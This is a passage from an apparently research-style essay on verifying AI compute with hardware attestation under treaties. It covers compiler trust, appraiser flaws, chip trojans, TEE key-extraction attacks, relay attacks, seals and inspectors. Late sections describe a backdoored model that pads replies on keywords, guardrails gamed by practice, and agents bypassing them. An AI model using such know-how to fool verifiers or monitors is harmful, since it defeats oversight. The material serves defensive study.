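Attestation wouldn't have detected a login program built with the rigged compiler. The expected hash would have come from that same program, so the measurement would have matched. Reproducible builds, in which anyone can compile the published source and get an identical binary, don't solve the problem either if everyone uses the same rigged compiler.

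### Compiling the compiler twice

Wheeler's reply, diverse double-compiling, uses a second compiler to check the first. Henry Spencer had suggested the idea in 1998, and Wheeler worked it out in detail and demonstrated it. The suspect compiler's source has to be available, and the method has four steps:

1. Compile the suspect's source with the suspect itself. The result should match the suspect bit for bit. A rigged compiler can pass this test, but one that fails can't go through the rest of the procedure.
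2. Compile the same source with an unrelated second compiler. This produces a new compiler. Its binary looks different from the suspect's, because a different tool made it, but it should behave in the same way.
3. Use the new compiler to compile the source once more.
4. Compare the result with the suspect, bit for bit.

If the source describes the suspect accurately, the suspect and the new compiler behave identically. They must then produce the same file from the same source, so the results of steps 1 and 3 match. If the suspect contains a hidden trick, it can't insert the trick in steps 2 and 3 because it doesn't run in either step, so the files differ.

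Wheeler's later dissertation, *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (2010), includes a test on a compiler that another researcher had rigged. The rigged compiler correctly compiled a factorial function but altered a login program. Double-compiling reproduced the clean version of the compiler exactly, and comparing it with the rigged binary exposed the extra code.

The method assumes that the second compiler isn't rigged in the same way as the first. It may have faults or tricks of its own, as long as they don't affect this source in the same way. Wheeler suggests choosing a compiler written by different people, preferably an older one, and running it on a different type of machine. An attacker who doesn't know which compiler the auditor will pick has to rig every candidate to produce the same hidden code. The auditor can also write a new compiler, which can be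 slow because it only has to compile one program.

This suits rival states well because each can use its own compiler without trusting the other's. A match shows only that nothing is hidden from someone who reads the source, so auditors still have to check the source for backdoors.

Thompson's argument is therefore weaker than it first appears. He showed that a chain of tools can't be used to verify itself, but an auditor can detect a fault in it by using a second, independent chain. The regress then stops at the assumption that two unrelated tools don't share the same fault, which is much easier to accept than the assumption that one particular tool is trustworthy.

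### A missing check in an appraiser

The appraiser's code is probably the easiest part of the system to examine, and a flaw recently found in Veraison, a widely used open-source appraiser, shows why it should be examined. Veraison sends each machine a fresh nonce but relies on a separate module for each type of quote to check that the quote contains the same nonce. Sokolov (2026) reported in *A Challenge-Nonce Freshness Gap in Project Veraison's TPM Reference Schemes* that both of Veraison's TPM modules omitted this check.

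An operator could therefore have saved one quote from an approved server, changed the software, and submitted the old quote in answer to every later request. Veraison would have approved it because the signature was valid and the measurements matched. The signed verdict also repeated the new nonce, which made it look as if Veraison had checked the nonce.

Sokolov confirmed the flaw in one of the modules by replaying a quote to it, and found it in the other by reading the code. Three modules for other hardware, including AMD's SEV-SNP, did make the comparison. The TPM in the experiment was emulated, but this hardly matters, because a real TPM's quote would have gone through the same faulty code.

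The repair took one added line and a short policy. With both in place, a quote passed in its own session and failed when Sokolov replayed it in a new one. Sokolov reported the problem on 28 June 2026. On 10 July a contributor proposed a change that exposes the quote's nonce and adds replay tests. A maintainer approved the change, but it didn't include the policy that makes the comparison.

These modules are reference code, and Sokolov doesn't say that anyone exploited them. But the modules lacked one of the most basic checks in attestation, and other developers are supposed to copy them.

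A second appraiser would catch such a flaw only if it made the missing check. Sokolov wrote a separate program to confirm one of Veraison's approvals, but it also checked only the signature and the measurements, so it would have approved a replayed quote too. A verifier can learn more by sending its appraiser quotes that should fail, such as those with an old nonce, a wrong measurement or a revoked certificate. This takes little effort and needs nobody's permission, so faults in the appraiser are a weak reason to reject attestation, much weaker than faults in the chip.

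### Open designs for the root

Most chip makers keep their designs secret, so outsiders can't look for backdoors or mistakes. Several projects publish designs for roots of trust instead. Gloria Z names OpenTitan, Caliptra and Tropic Square, and notes that some open designs are already in commercial products such as Chromebooks.

Caliptra is meant for the large chips in data centres. According to *Mjolnir* (2026), Caliptra's firmware starts in three stages, beginning with permanent code in ROM. OpenTitan has a program called ROM_EXT that checks the owner's firmware before starting it and restricts what that firmware can access.

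These designs have many places where mistakes can occur. In Caliptra, the hardware controls access to the mailbox through which other components send commands, but the firmware decides what each command does and whether the sender may use it. In OpenTitan, the owner's code can ask ROM_EXT to change the minimum security version that firmware must have, or to transfer the device to a new owner. A mistake in handling either request could undermine the root even if its cryptography is sound.

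Publishing the design lets both sides of a treaty search for such mistakes, and AI can now help them. *Mjolnir* describes AI agents that find and reproduce vulnerabilities in root-of-trust firmware and in RTL, the code engineers use to generate a chip's circuits. At the *AViD Workshop 2026*, Adam Chlipala of MIT discussed how cheaper formal verification, which proves mathematically that a design meets its specification, could eliminate many vulnerabilities. Each side can run these tools on its own computers, so it doesn't have to accept the other's findings.

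But an open design doesn't prove that a particular chip matches it, because the foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies, could build something slightly different. Wheeler's dissertation explains why double-compiling doesn't transfer easily from software to chips. Double-compiling requires an exact comparison, and small defects make real chips differ even when they are made faithfully from the same design. The auditor also needs the correct layout, but foundries and the suppliers of ready-made circuit blocks often keep parts of it secret even from the chip's designers.

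### Photographing the finished chip

The most direct check is to photograph a finished chip and compare it with the design files. In 2023 Puschner and colleagues tried this on four chips in which they had replaced some components. They ground each chip down from the back, photographed it with an electron microscope, and used software to look for components that didn't match the design files. The chips came from four generations, named after nominal feature sizes of 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres (nm).

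The method found every replacement in the three older generations. All the replacements it missed were in the 28 nm chip, which also produced most of the false alarms. Puschner and colleagues couldn't tell whether this was because the images were poor or because the components really looked alike.

Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions*, used the same images to find out. Designers assemble a chip's logic from a library of standard cells, small circuits that each perform a simple operation. The researchers averaged many images of each cell type to remove noise, then compared the positions of the vias, the tiny vertical connections that appear as bright spots.

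Their method caught every replacement in the original experiment, including those at 28 nm. But in all four generations, they also found pairs of cells that do different things but look the same or almost the same in the images. Most of these pairs do opposite things, such as a buffer, which passes on a 1 as a 1, and an inverter, which turns it into a 0. The smallest generation had markedly more lookalikes. The problem came mainly from the cell libraries, so sharper images of the same kind probably wouldn't solve it.

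Puschner and colleagues did not look for lookalikes when they chose their replacements, but a real attacker would. Dorschel and colleagues used pairs of lookalikes to design a backdoor in Ibex, the open processor that OpenTitan uses. The backdoor gives an ordinary program the operating system's privileges, and this type of inspection would not reveal it. One person at the factory with access to the design files could make the swap alone.

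One defence is to leave the lookalike cells out of the design, which Dorschel and colleagues expect to have little effect on chip area or speed. This wouldn't stop a foundry from changing the silicon in other ways, such as altering its chemical doping, which their study didn't cover. Special imaging can reveal doping, but imaging a whole chip this way would be expensive and difficult.

The other obstacle is that this kind of imaging destroys the chip. *Hardware Trojan Detection Using Unsupervised Deep Learning* (2022) points out that a foundry could alter only part of a batch, so clean samples don't prove the rest are clean. The odds are about the same as for sampled jobs. Destroying 300 of the 10,000 chips at random would very probably include an altered one if there were 100 of them, but probably not if there were only ten. The inspectors would also have to recognise an altered chip. X-rays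 can examine a chip without destroying it, but Dorschel and colleagues report that showing enough detail requires a particle accelerator.

Designers can also try to leave an attacker no room to add anything. In the competition described in *Trojan Insertion versus Layout Defenses for Modern ICs*, 23 designers in four teams hardened layouts for 7 nm chips while three experts tried to insert malicious circuits. Even the best layouts had some weaknesses the experts could exploit.

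The GPUs in AI data centres are made on much newer processes than 28 nm and have billions of transistors, so imaging can't currently certify a whole GPU. But a root of trust doesn't need to be fast, so a vendor could make it as a separate chip on an older process, from a published design without lookalike cells, and let inspectors destroy as many samples as they liked. The drawback is that a separate chip, like a TPM, has access only to what other components send it.

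### Processors from before the dispute

Arms-control researchers have taken simplicity further. A device that inspectors use to confirm that a warhead is genuine has to satisfy a host who fears that it leaks secrets and an inspector who fears that it contains a hidden switch. Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built one around the 6502, a 1970s processor, using an Apple IIe.

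They give two reasons to trust such an old chip. First, it has only 4,237 transistors and runs at about a million cycles a second, which leaves little capacity for hidden functions. Second, nobody in the 1970s could plausibly have rigged it to defeat an inspection system that didn't exist yet. Wheeler recommends old compilers for the same reason. Hobbyists have since photographed the 6502 and reconstructed its entire circuit, so it may be the best understood processor in the world.

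The device measured gamma rays for two to three minutes, sorted them into 12 energy ranges, and compared the totals with those from a reference object. Kütt and Glaser took 150 readings of a cobalt source and 150 of the same source with a little caesium added, and the device's scores clearly separated the two. Its program takes up about 4,000 bytes.

An inspector would have to confirm that the processor in the device was the original design. A company still makes the 6502, so a given chip may not be old. Kütt and Glaser planned to investigate X-ray microscopy and ways of proving a component's age. They had to add two new circuit cards with more modern parts, which both sides would need to examine.

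The same approach can cover only a small part of AI verification, because a 6502 couldn't rerun a model or keep up with a data centre's traffic. Even at one operation per cycle, it would need more than 30 years to do what one AI chip does in a second. It could compare two short hashes and light a lamp if they matched, which would suit the final step in Cankaya's guarded room.

### Roots from rival countries

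If neither side can fully inspect a modern chip, each could supply its own hardware root. This applies Wheeler's idea to hardware, since the two roots don't both have to be trustworthy. The operator can cheat only if both are faulty in a way that produces the same false result, which is unlikely if their manufacturers answer to rival governments.

Suppose a server has two TPMs, one from each country, and the same startup code sends its measurements to both. If that code is rigged, both chips will sign the same false value, and the second chip will provide no independent check.

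Each chip would therefore need to read the firmware for itself. Some designs already allow this. *Mjolnir* describes OpenPRoT, an open-source project for roots of trust that check the firmware of a server's other components before letting them start. Two such chips could each hash the same firmware and sign the result, and an appraiser could reject the server if the hashes differed.

Hardware-rooted attestation could confirm which firmware a GPU was about to load, but not whether the GPU's circuits followed it. To check the circuits, the verifier would still depend on the GPU's maker or on evidence from outside the chip, such as power readings and reruns of sampled jobs.

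## Whether attestation survives when the party being checked owns the chip

Using two roots of trust from rival countries would reduce the need to trust either manufacturer, but the operator would still have physical access to both chips. An operator that can't persuade a manufacturer to cheat can open a server and attack the chip directly. Chip makers designed TEEs mainly to resist hostile software, and they promise much less protection against physical attacks.

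### The attackers that chip makers had in mind

The typical TEE customer rents a server and worries about software attacks from the cloud company's administrators and other tenants. Google reviewed version 1.5 of Intel's TDX and listed the threats it has to withstand, including a hostile hypervisor, operating system, startup firmware and neighbouring virtual machines. TDX should keep a customer's data secret and unaltered even if an attacker controls all of them. An operator that owns the data centre can also physically open the hardware.

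This limit originally came from cost. In *Bootstrapping Trust in a “Trusted” Platform* (2008), Parno explained that most computers had a TPM instead of a full secure coprocessor because the TPM was cheaper. It was cheaper partly because its designers aimed to stop only software attacks. Parno concluded that nobody can trust a TPM that an adversary physically holds.

In a paper on memory protection, Intel (2025) describes what SGX and TDX cover, as well as an optional mode that adds a cryptographic check to each block of memory.

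| Protection | Against software | Against physical attack | Against physical attack, with the optional mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping data secret | Yes | Partial | Partial |
| Preventing changes to data | Yes | No | Partial |
| Stopping an attacker from putting old data back | Yes | No | No |

Other Intel documents make the protection sound broader. In its original white paper on TDX, Intel described defenses against "limited forms of attacks that use physical access to the platform memory", including active attacks on the memory's connections. Kodalapura, writing for Intel, lists "simple physical attack protection" among TDX's objectives and gives memory probing as an example. A customer could easily have thought that TDX protected against the attacks researchers published in 2025.

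### Keys recovered for less than $1,000

SecurityWeek reports that researchers broke the protections of AMD's TEE in late 2024 with $10 worth of equipment. More damaging results followed in autumn 2025. KU Leuven announced that its researchers and colleagues in Birmingham had used an attack called Battering RAM to extract sensitive information from protected servers with a module that cost less than 50 euros. At about the same time, WireTap, by a team from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, recovered a signing key from Intel's SGX. Four weeks later, the team's TEE.fail extended the work to current servers. The Hacker News (2025) quotes the team as saying that it extracted secret attestation keys, in some cases from fully updated machines that still had trusted status.

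*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes a newer attack that needs no physical access. It uses software to recover the root seed from which an AMD EPYC Milan processor derives its attestation keys. AMD normally changes the key when it updates the firmware, but that doesn't lock out someone who already has the seed.

| Attack | Products affected | Equipment | Attestation keys |
|---|---|---|---|
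| Battering RAM | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP, with older DDR4 memory | Under €50 | Intel accepts that it exposes SGX keys |
| WireTap | Intel SGX, with DDR4 memory | Under $1,000 | Recovered in under 45 minutes |
| TEE.fail | Intel SGX and TDX and AMD SEV-SNP, with current DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 | Recovered, in some cases from fully updated machines |
| *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* | AMD EPYC Milan | None, since the attack uses only software | Root seed recovered |

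The times and some of the costs come from *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer at Ritual, a company that uses TEEs. According to the post, the researchers used the keys from WireTap to forge quotes that Intel's own verification library accepted. They used one to join the test version of Secret Network, a blockchain that relies on SGX, and received a secret that the network gives only to trusted machines. With the keys from TEE.fail, they forged a TDX quote full of nonsensical measurements, and it passed at Intel's highest trust level.

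TEE.fail also undermined attestation for NVIDIA's GPUs, without needing a key from any GPU. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) notes that a verifier checks the GPU's report together with a quote from the CPU. A forged CPU quote was therefore enough to let the researchers run GPU work outside any TEE and still pass NVIDIA's attestation. An Ars Technica article, *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure enclave defenses*, counts NVIDIA's confidential computing among the protections that TEE.fail defeated.

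The GPU's own memory is harder to reach. The three physical attacks of 2025 depended on access to the connection between a processor and separate memory modules. In an H100, the main memory sits inside the same package as the processor, so that connection is not exposed. This would probably make a similar attack slower and more expensive, though a well-equipped state can open the package. The shared package gives little protection while the GPU takes its instructions from a CPU with ordinary memory modules, and none against a software flaw like the one in Milan.

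The attack would take the operator of the 10,000 chips very little effort. At eight GPUs to a server, 100 chips occupy 13 servers. At the Ritual engineer's figure of about 15 minutes per key for TEE.fail, recovering all 13 keys would take a little over three hours. The operator could then train a model on those servers and send the verifier forged quotes reporting inference. Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, points out that the attacker also has to compromise the operating system's kernel. This requirement would hinder an intruder but not the operator, who installed the kernel.

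### How the vendors replied

Neither Intel nor AMD disputed the results. AMD said in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it planned no mitigations because "physical vector attacks are out of scope for AMD SEV-SNP". Intel gave the same reason for not issuing a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws, for WireTap or Battering RAM. When TEE.fail appeared, Intel said in its own *TEE.fail* (2025) that its position had not changed.

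Researchers who build on these products often make the same exclusion. For example, *PAL*M* (2026) proposes a way to attest to properties of large AI models. It assumes the adversary controls the host machine, but excludes attacks on the memory connection and physical swapping of GPUs.

The exclusion is reasonable for a product that Intel and AMD sell mainly to cloud customers, but it leaves the verifier without an easy fix. Intel recommends the optional memory check against attacks like Battering RAM, but its table shows that the check only partly protects secrets. The check also makes the memory less reliable, because it uses space that would otherwise hold error-correcting codes. *TEE Anchor* (2026) says that a real fix requires changing the encryption circuits inside the CPU, and calls this unrealistic as of 2026, partly because performance has already been a reason not to use stronger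 protection. Gloria Z is more hopeful and regards the security flaws in TEEs as numerous but fixable. Even if she is right about future chips, a software update can't replace the circuits in the 10,000 chips the operator already has.

Intel also advises anyone relying on a quote to understand how well the owner physically protects the machine, which makes the data centre's physical security part of the evidence.

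### A genuine chip in the wrong place

Even if nobody has stolen a key and every vendor is honest, the verifier still has to know which machine produced the quote. Parno noticed that the manufacturer's certificate shows only that a key belongs to some genuine TPM. He described a cuckoo attack, in which Alice wants to check the computer on her desk, but malware on it forwards her request to a second computer that belongs to the attacker and runs approved software. The second computer returns a valid quote, so Alice trusts the infected computer on her desk.

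He wrote the problem out in formal logic and derived a contradiction, in which Alice's computer is both trusted and untrusted:

- Alice vouches for the physical security of her own computer, and the computer reports that a certain TPM is inside it. A TPM inside a secure computer is trustworthy, so the computer is too.
- The same TPM is really inside the attacker's machine, which is not physically secure. The TPM is therefore untrustworthy, and so is any computer that relies on it.

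The faulty step is relying on the computer's own report of which TPM it contains. This is another instance of premise 3 of the regress argument, because the machine being checked produces the record of where each chip is.

Disconnecting Alice's computer from the network wouldn't solve the problem, because the attacker owns the second TPM and could extract its key and give a copy to the malware. Timing the answer didn't work either, because TPMs then took half a second or more to sign, long enough for light to circle the earth about four times. A much faster chip would allow a tighter limit, such as a microsecond, which would mean the answer came from less than 150 metres away. But this would only show that the key was nearby, and the attacker could have put a copy in the next rack.

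Parno found two kinds of repair. The user can connect directly to the TPM through a channel that the computer's software can't alter, or a trusted person can state which TPM is in which computer.

The data centre's operator could keep 100 approved chips in another building and have them respond to attestation checks in place of 100 chips that are training a model. The operator would need 100 extra GPUs but wouldn't have to break the security of any chip.

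### Tying a key to a machine and its owner

*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) points out that every Intel CPU has an identifier that can link its quotes to a known machine. If a cloud company moves a workload to another server, the identifier changes and the verifier has to learn about the move. Somebody also has to record which identifier belongs to which machine.

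According to the Ritual engineer's post, Amazon and Microsoft sign a statement that a protected machine is running in their cloud, but Google did not do so for its ordinary TDX and SEV-SNP machines when the post appeared. The engineer could have run Google's published firmware in a basement and obtained a quote that looked just like one from Google's data centre.

A draft standard from Intel would give all owners of its chips a common way to make such statements. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines a signed record that ties one chip's identity to a named owner. The owner can sign the record or leave that to somebody else, but Intel doesn't sign it, and the record is only as trustworthy as whoever signs. It names an owner but not a building, so it wouldn't reveal that the 100 chips were answering from elsewhere if the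 same company owned both sets.

A treaty would need a statement about place, and the inspectors would have to sign it themselves. They could combine Parno's two repairs in four steps:

1. Reset the chip, if it allows this, so that it creates a new identity. Bronk and colleagues note that a factory reset does this on Intel's platforms, and that statements about the old identity then no longer apply.
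2. Connect an inspector's device directly to the chip and read its public key.
3. Sign a statement that links the key to a particular server in a particular rack, with an early expiry date.
4. Close the server inside an enclosure that shows whether anyone has opened it.

The reset is there because the operator may have had the chip for years before the inspectors arrived. The reset wouldn't help if the operator had already copied a secret that the manufacturer permanently built into the chip, such as AMD's root seed. In that case, inspectors would need to receive the chips straight from the factory.

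A group of companies has started a similar scheme for commercial servers, Proof of Cloud, in which human witnesses confirm that a provider controls a particular machine. The Ritual engineer doubts that checking every CPU in person can scale to an open network. Checking is easier under a treaty, which covers a known set of machines. If registering a server took 20 minutes, five inspectors working 40 hours a week could register all 1,250 in about two weeks.

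### Enclosures, guards and short-lived keys

After registration, someone has to keep the operator away from the chips. Participants at the *AViD Workshop 2026* saw a need for enclosures that prevent physical attacks, or at least detect and record them. Shahin Tajik of Worcester Polytechnic Institute presented ways to detect tampering from the physical properties of the AI hardware. Such methods might detect a device that someone attached without disturbing the outside of the enclosure.

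The main difficulty in running an enclosure is that servers break. If each of the 1,250 servers needed one repair a year, inspectors would have to watch somebody open and reseal three or four of them every day. They would also have to check every spare part, since a replacement board could itself have been tampered with. The operator could leave broken servers sealed until the next scheduled visit, but it would lose the use of eight GPUs per server until then.

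Cameras and guards are already common in data centres. Google's have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of access control, according to the Ritual engineer. These measures protect the operator's customers from intruders and rogue employees. They don't protect a rival state from the operator, because the guards would let the operator in. Inspectors would need their own cameras, and the operator would worry about what else those cameras could see.

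Revocation cancels a key's certificate after something has gone wrong. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* describes a scheme from OPAQUE, the company behind TRACE. The scheme's key broker checks for revoked certificates before unlocking a model, and the model's owner can withdraw access later. But the broker can't distinguish the real chip's signature from one made with a stolen copy of its key. Someone has to discover the theft before the certificate can be revoked, which may be hard because a careful thief leaves the chip working normally.

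Verifiers can't simply revoke every vulnerable chip either. TEE.fail affects every TDX-capable server processor that Intel shipped from the fourth generation of Xeon until the attack was published, so revocation would end attestation on nearly all the hardware in use. Gloria Z adds that companies tend to neglect revocation even where it would work, because it disrupts daily business.

Keys or endorsements that expire quickly limit the damage from a theft even if nobody notices it. If a key lasts for a week, a thief who got into the building once can use it for at most a week. But an operator that owns the chip can recover the next key too. Short lifetimes require a reliable service to issue replacements, and designers may be tempted to choose longer ones. Bronk and colleagues advise short periods, but their draft provides no way to revoke a single ownership record before it expires, and Intel's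 tool for creating these records defaults to five years.

### Whether the regress starts again

Physical seals, camera footage and inspectors' notes are all records that someone has to supervise, and a hardware root was appealing because it seemed not to need that supervision. If the operator's staff fit the seals and keep the footage, the regress returns in full. They can leave the visit in which somebody opened a server out of the visitor log, and the log will look the same as a complete one. An attestation quote would then be no more reliable than the operator's word that nobody had touched the chip.

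If the verifier's inspectors fit the seals, premise 3 fails again, because the operator no longer writes those records. The hardware root now depends on an outside witness, but the inspectors only have to establish that nobody opened 1,250 boxes. They do not have to observe everything that 10,000 chips compute, which no state would allow, and they can inspect the seals without learning anything about the conversations inside the boxes. The regress has therefore narrowed from the whole history of the data centre to a physical condition that people can check by eye.

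Some of the original difficulty remains because inspectors have to verify a negative claim, that nobody has tampered with the hardware. A camera that fails for 15 minutes leaves enough time for the TEE.fail attack. A good seal covers such gaps because, once broken, it stays broken until an inspector sees it, but inspectors have to be confident that the operator can't copy or repair it.

Seals also delay the evidence, because a quote is provisional until an inspector finds the enclosure intact. The 100 hidden chips from the earlier example would need about 116 days to reach the draft treaty's threshold, so monthly inspections would reveal the broken seals in time. A thousand hidden chips would reach it in less than 12 days, so monthly inspections would expose the cheating too late to prevent it.

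### The answer for a company and for a state

In a commercial audit, an AI company that rents its servers from a large cloud provider can't reach the hardware without help from the provider's staff. *TEE Anchor* expects machines in guarded data centres to resist physical attacks better. Someone would have to get equipment past the guards, fit it to a working server and return for the results, and several people would probably know. A company that only wants to save money by serving a cheaper model is unlikely to take that risk. Attestation therefore remains good evidence here, as long as the provider also signs a statement that the machine is in its care.

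People with money at stake have reached a similar conclusion. According to the Ritual engineer, every blockchain network that published a response to the 2025 attacks either already restricted who could run a machine or began to do so. None said a valid attestation quote alone would be enough to join.

An AI company that owns its data centre could recover keys in an afternoon, deterred only by the law and the risk that an employee might disclose it. Those deterrents may be enough for the second of the four audit levels described by Brundage and colleagues, where auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them. At higher levels, auditors should ask to put their own seals on at least a random sample of servers.

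Under a treaty, an attestation quote by itself is very weak evidence. The state has the chips, the guards and skilled engineers, and it can order a domestic cloud company to sign any statement about custody that the treaty requires. Gloria Z describes extracting keys as "relatively low-hanging fruit" in this setting. Attestation becomes useful again only if inspectors control the chips from an early stage, register the keys, fit the seals and return often.

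By that point, most of the assurance comes from the inspectors, but they can't provide the chip's quote, which describes the software that a server loaded. An intact seal shows only that nobody has opened the server. The verifier would still need readings from outside the chip, because a flaw like the one in AMD's Milan processors could let the operator get a key without breaking a seal.

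## What a genuine attestation leaves unproved

Even if inspectors have sealed every server, nobody has copied a key, and the chips work exactly as designed, an operator could still mislead the verifier without forging anything, because a genuine quote covers very little. *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), a primer on AMD's TEE, lists what a quote establishes: that the hardware is genuine, which firmware version it has, which bytes the virtual machine started with, and what extra data the virtual machine submitted for signing. A quote doesn't establish that the code is secure, that it does what its vendor claims, or that nobody has compromised it since it started.

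### Inputs that the hash leaves out

A program's behaviour depends on its settings as well as its code. If the measurement omits a setting, the behaviour can change while the hash stays the same.

The best documented case is Private Processing, WhatsApp's private AI service, which uses confidential virtual machines to hide messages even from Meta, WhatsApp's owner. Before the launch, Meta hired the security firm Trail of Bits to look for ways Meta's own engineers could get round this protection. Six consultants spent most of February 2025 examining the source code and the working system. *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing* (Hess, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) reports 28 problems, eight of high severity.

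One of the eight involved a disk of configuration files that the host computer gave the virtual machine at startup. The measurement didn't cover this disk. One of its files set environment variables, which are settings that programs read when they start, and one such variable makes Linux load extra code into a program. An insider could have set that variable and put malicious code on the same disk, disguised as a file the virtual machine expected to copy. The code would have run with full privileges and could have sent users' messages to the insider. The quote would still have been valid, because none of the measured bytes would have changed.

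Another attack used the tables that describe a computer's hardware to its operating system. The hypervisor supplies these tables, and they can contain small programs. Hess and colleagues created a table for a nonexistent device and used it to write a value of their choice into the virtual machine's memory. The launch measurement didn't cover the tables either.

To fix the two faults, Meta now rejects environment variables that contain unusual characters or have dangerous names, and uses a new bootloader that checks the hardware tables, so that tampering with them changes the measurement. *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (Trail of Bits, 2026) gives the general rule that a TEE has to measure everything it loads or treat it as hostile. Before the launch, Meta fixed 16 of the 28 problems fully and four partly, and chose not to fix the other eight,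 which were minor.

The current version of Meta's *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025) describes much wider coverage. The launch measurement includes the firmware, the kernel and its startup options. The virtual machine then checks the application, its configuration, the prompts and the models against an external log and includes the results in its attestation.

Honest changes to settings can matter just as much. In spring 2026, users of Claude Code, a coding agent made by the AI company Anthropic, complained for six weeks that it had got worse. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints to Three Overlapping Product Changes* (2026) reports that one cause was a change on 4 March that lowered the model's default reasoning effort from high to medium. Anthropic says that on 16 April it also added an instruction to the system prompt (the standing text a model receives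 before the user's request) to make answers shorter. Combined with other prompt changes, this instruction hurt coding quality, and the company withdrew it four days later. The model's weights were the same throughout, so a quote covering only the weights would not have changed.

The best fix is to measure the whole configuration. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) describes a design in which the quote covers the startup commands and attached storage as well as the program. A loader then checks the model's weights, configuration and tokenizer before the model can start. If a setting arrives with each request, as reasoning effort can, it also has to go into that request's signed record. Many systems don't go this far. Sokolov notes that some deployments measure the boot process but not the model.

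Gloria Z warns that a badly designed scheme for hashing a model's weights could give two different models the same hash, even if the hash function has no flaw. For example, one model might store the weights 1 to 6 as a table with two rows of three, and another as three rows of two. The two tables produce different calculations, but a scheme that hashed only the numbers in order would give both the same hash, so the scheme has to hash the layout too.

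### Changes after launch

The launch measurement also doesn't cover changes made after the virtual machine starts. If the virtual machine's kernel has a flaw, an attacker could use it to alter a program that was sound at launch. Meta restarts its virtual machines regularly, which removes such changes but doesn't reveal them.

*Attestation is All You Need* (2026) proposes checking an agent's behaviour repeatedly while it runs. Its system, AEGIS, compares the agent's activity with a profile of what the agent may do, once a second in the tests. These checks can contain an attack but don't prevent its first step, and a second is long enough for an agent to send an email. The profile can also have gaps, and any action it fails to restrict counts as permitted. The system relies on the kernel to report the activity, so it would be little help against an attacker who had already taken over the kernel.

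### What a hash says about behaviour

Even a measurement that covers everything only identifies the software, so someone has to evaluate separately whether the software is any good. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) gives the example of a funding body that uses a model to score applications. Attestation can show that the same approved model applied the same criteria to every applicant. If the model is badly trained, or the criteria favour a certain style of proposal, the scores will be poor even though the attestation is valid.

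A developer might advertise a guardrail, a filter that checks an agent's actions or answers, without running it. Jin, Duan and colleagues (2026) built a system to address this problem, described in *Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It*. A TEE measures an open-source program that contains the guardrail, which then loads the developer's private agent. Everything going into or out of the agent passes through the program. Each answer can come with a quote that covers the program and a hash of the question and answer, so a user can check that the guardrail ran without seeing how the agent works.

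The researchers separately changed a line of the guardrail, a byte of the quote, and the answer itself, and the check detected every change. The enclave made the system about 34% slower on average. It also needed a machine that cost 19 cents an hour, compared with about one cent for a small ordinary server.

Jin and colleagues insist that the result is not a proof of safety, for several reasons:

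- Guardrails make mistakes. The safety filter in their tests, Llama Guard 3, caught 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were in fact safe.
- Because the guardrail is open source, a dishonest developer can practise against a private copy until harmful answers get through. A financial news agent could then give misleading advice with a valid proof attached.
- The TEE doesn't measure the developer's agent. If the agent can run commands inside the enclave, it may be able to bypass the guardrail.

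Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to text prompts, which can't execute commands, and asking users to accept only guardrails that have held up well in public testing. Their setup had a further gap, because the program sent text to an outside service that ran Llama Guard. The attestation quote therefore covered the code that requested a judgment but not the model that made it. They leave users to decide whether to trust such services.

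### Models that nobody can rebuild

For ordinary software, reproducible builds let an auditor connect a hash to source code that people can read. Hess and colleagues found that outsiders couldn't do this for WhatsApp because nobody could rebuild its virtual machine images from public sources. They also described how an insider might exploit this. The bootloader is supposed to compare all 32 bytes of the kernel's hash with the expected value, but an engineer could substitute a version that compared only the first four, and Meta would publish the altered image's hash as usual. Four bytes have about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough for a computer to search for a malicious file whose hash matches those four bytes. Meta had partly fixed this problem by the end of the review, and reproducible builds would fix the rest.

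Reproducible builds don't work for trained models. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) distinguishes symbolic artifacts, such as scripts and configuration files, from trained ones, such as a model's weights. People can inspect a symbolic artifact or regenerate it from its source. A trained artifact gets its behaviour from data and partly random processes, so inspection doesn't reveal what it will do, and a second training run produces different weights. A matching hash therefore can't show that a model came from the procedure its developer describes.

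Wheeler's diverse double-compiling works because two honest builds of the same compiler source must produce identical files. An auditor who repeated a model's training would expect to get a different file even if the developer was honest, and couldn't tell a harmless difference from a planted one. Repeating the training would also take as much compute as the original run.

In an example from Hess and colleagues, a group of engineers trains a model to make its reply much longer, by padding it with invisible characters, whenever a message contains certain keywords. Encryption hides a reply's content but not its length, so the engineers can pick out the conversations that contain the keywords by watching the network. The attestation would still be valid, because the model is the one in the log. Meta agreed that this could happen but thought it would take a sophisticated attack to learn very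 little, and left it unfixed. Meta publishes the models' hashes in the outside log but keeps the models private, so independent researchers can't check them for such behaviour.

*When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026) recommends adding records of a model's origin, including how its developer fine-tuned it. The developer normally writes those records, so the verifier must again trust the party under suspicion. A TEE could instead run the training and sign a statement that links the data to the finished model, but the largest attested group of chips is far smaller than a leading training run needs. The verifier would also have to examine the data.

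The more practical fix is to test the model and tie the results to its hash, as Schnabl and colleagues did with their attested audits. This checks how the model behaves rather than how the developer made it. It can only find what the tests cover, so it would miss the planted behaviour if the tests left out the keywords that trigger it.

### An accurate record of part of the evidence

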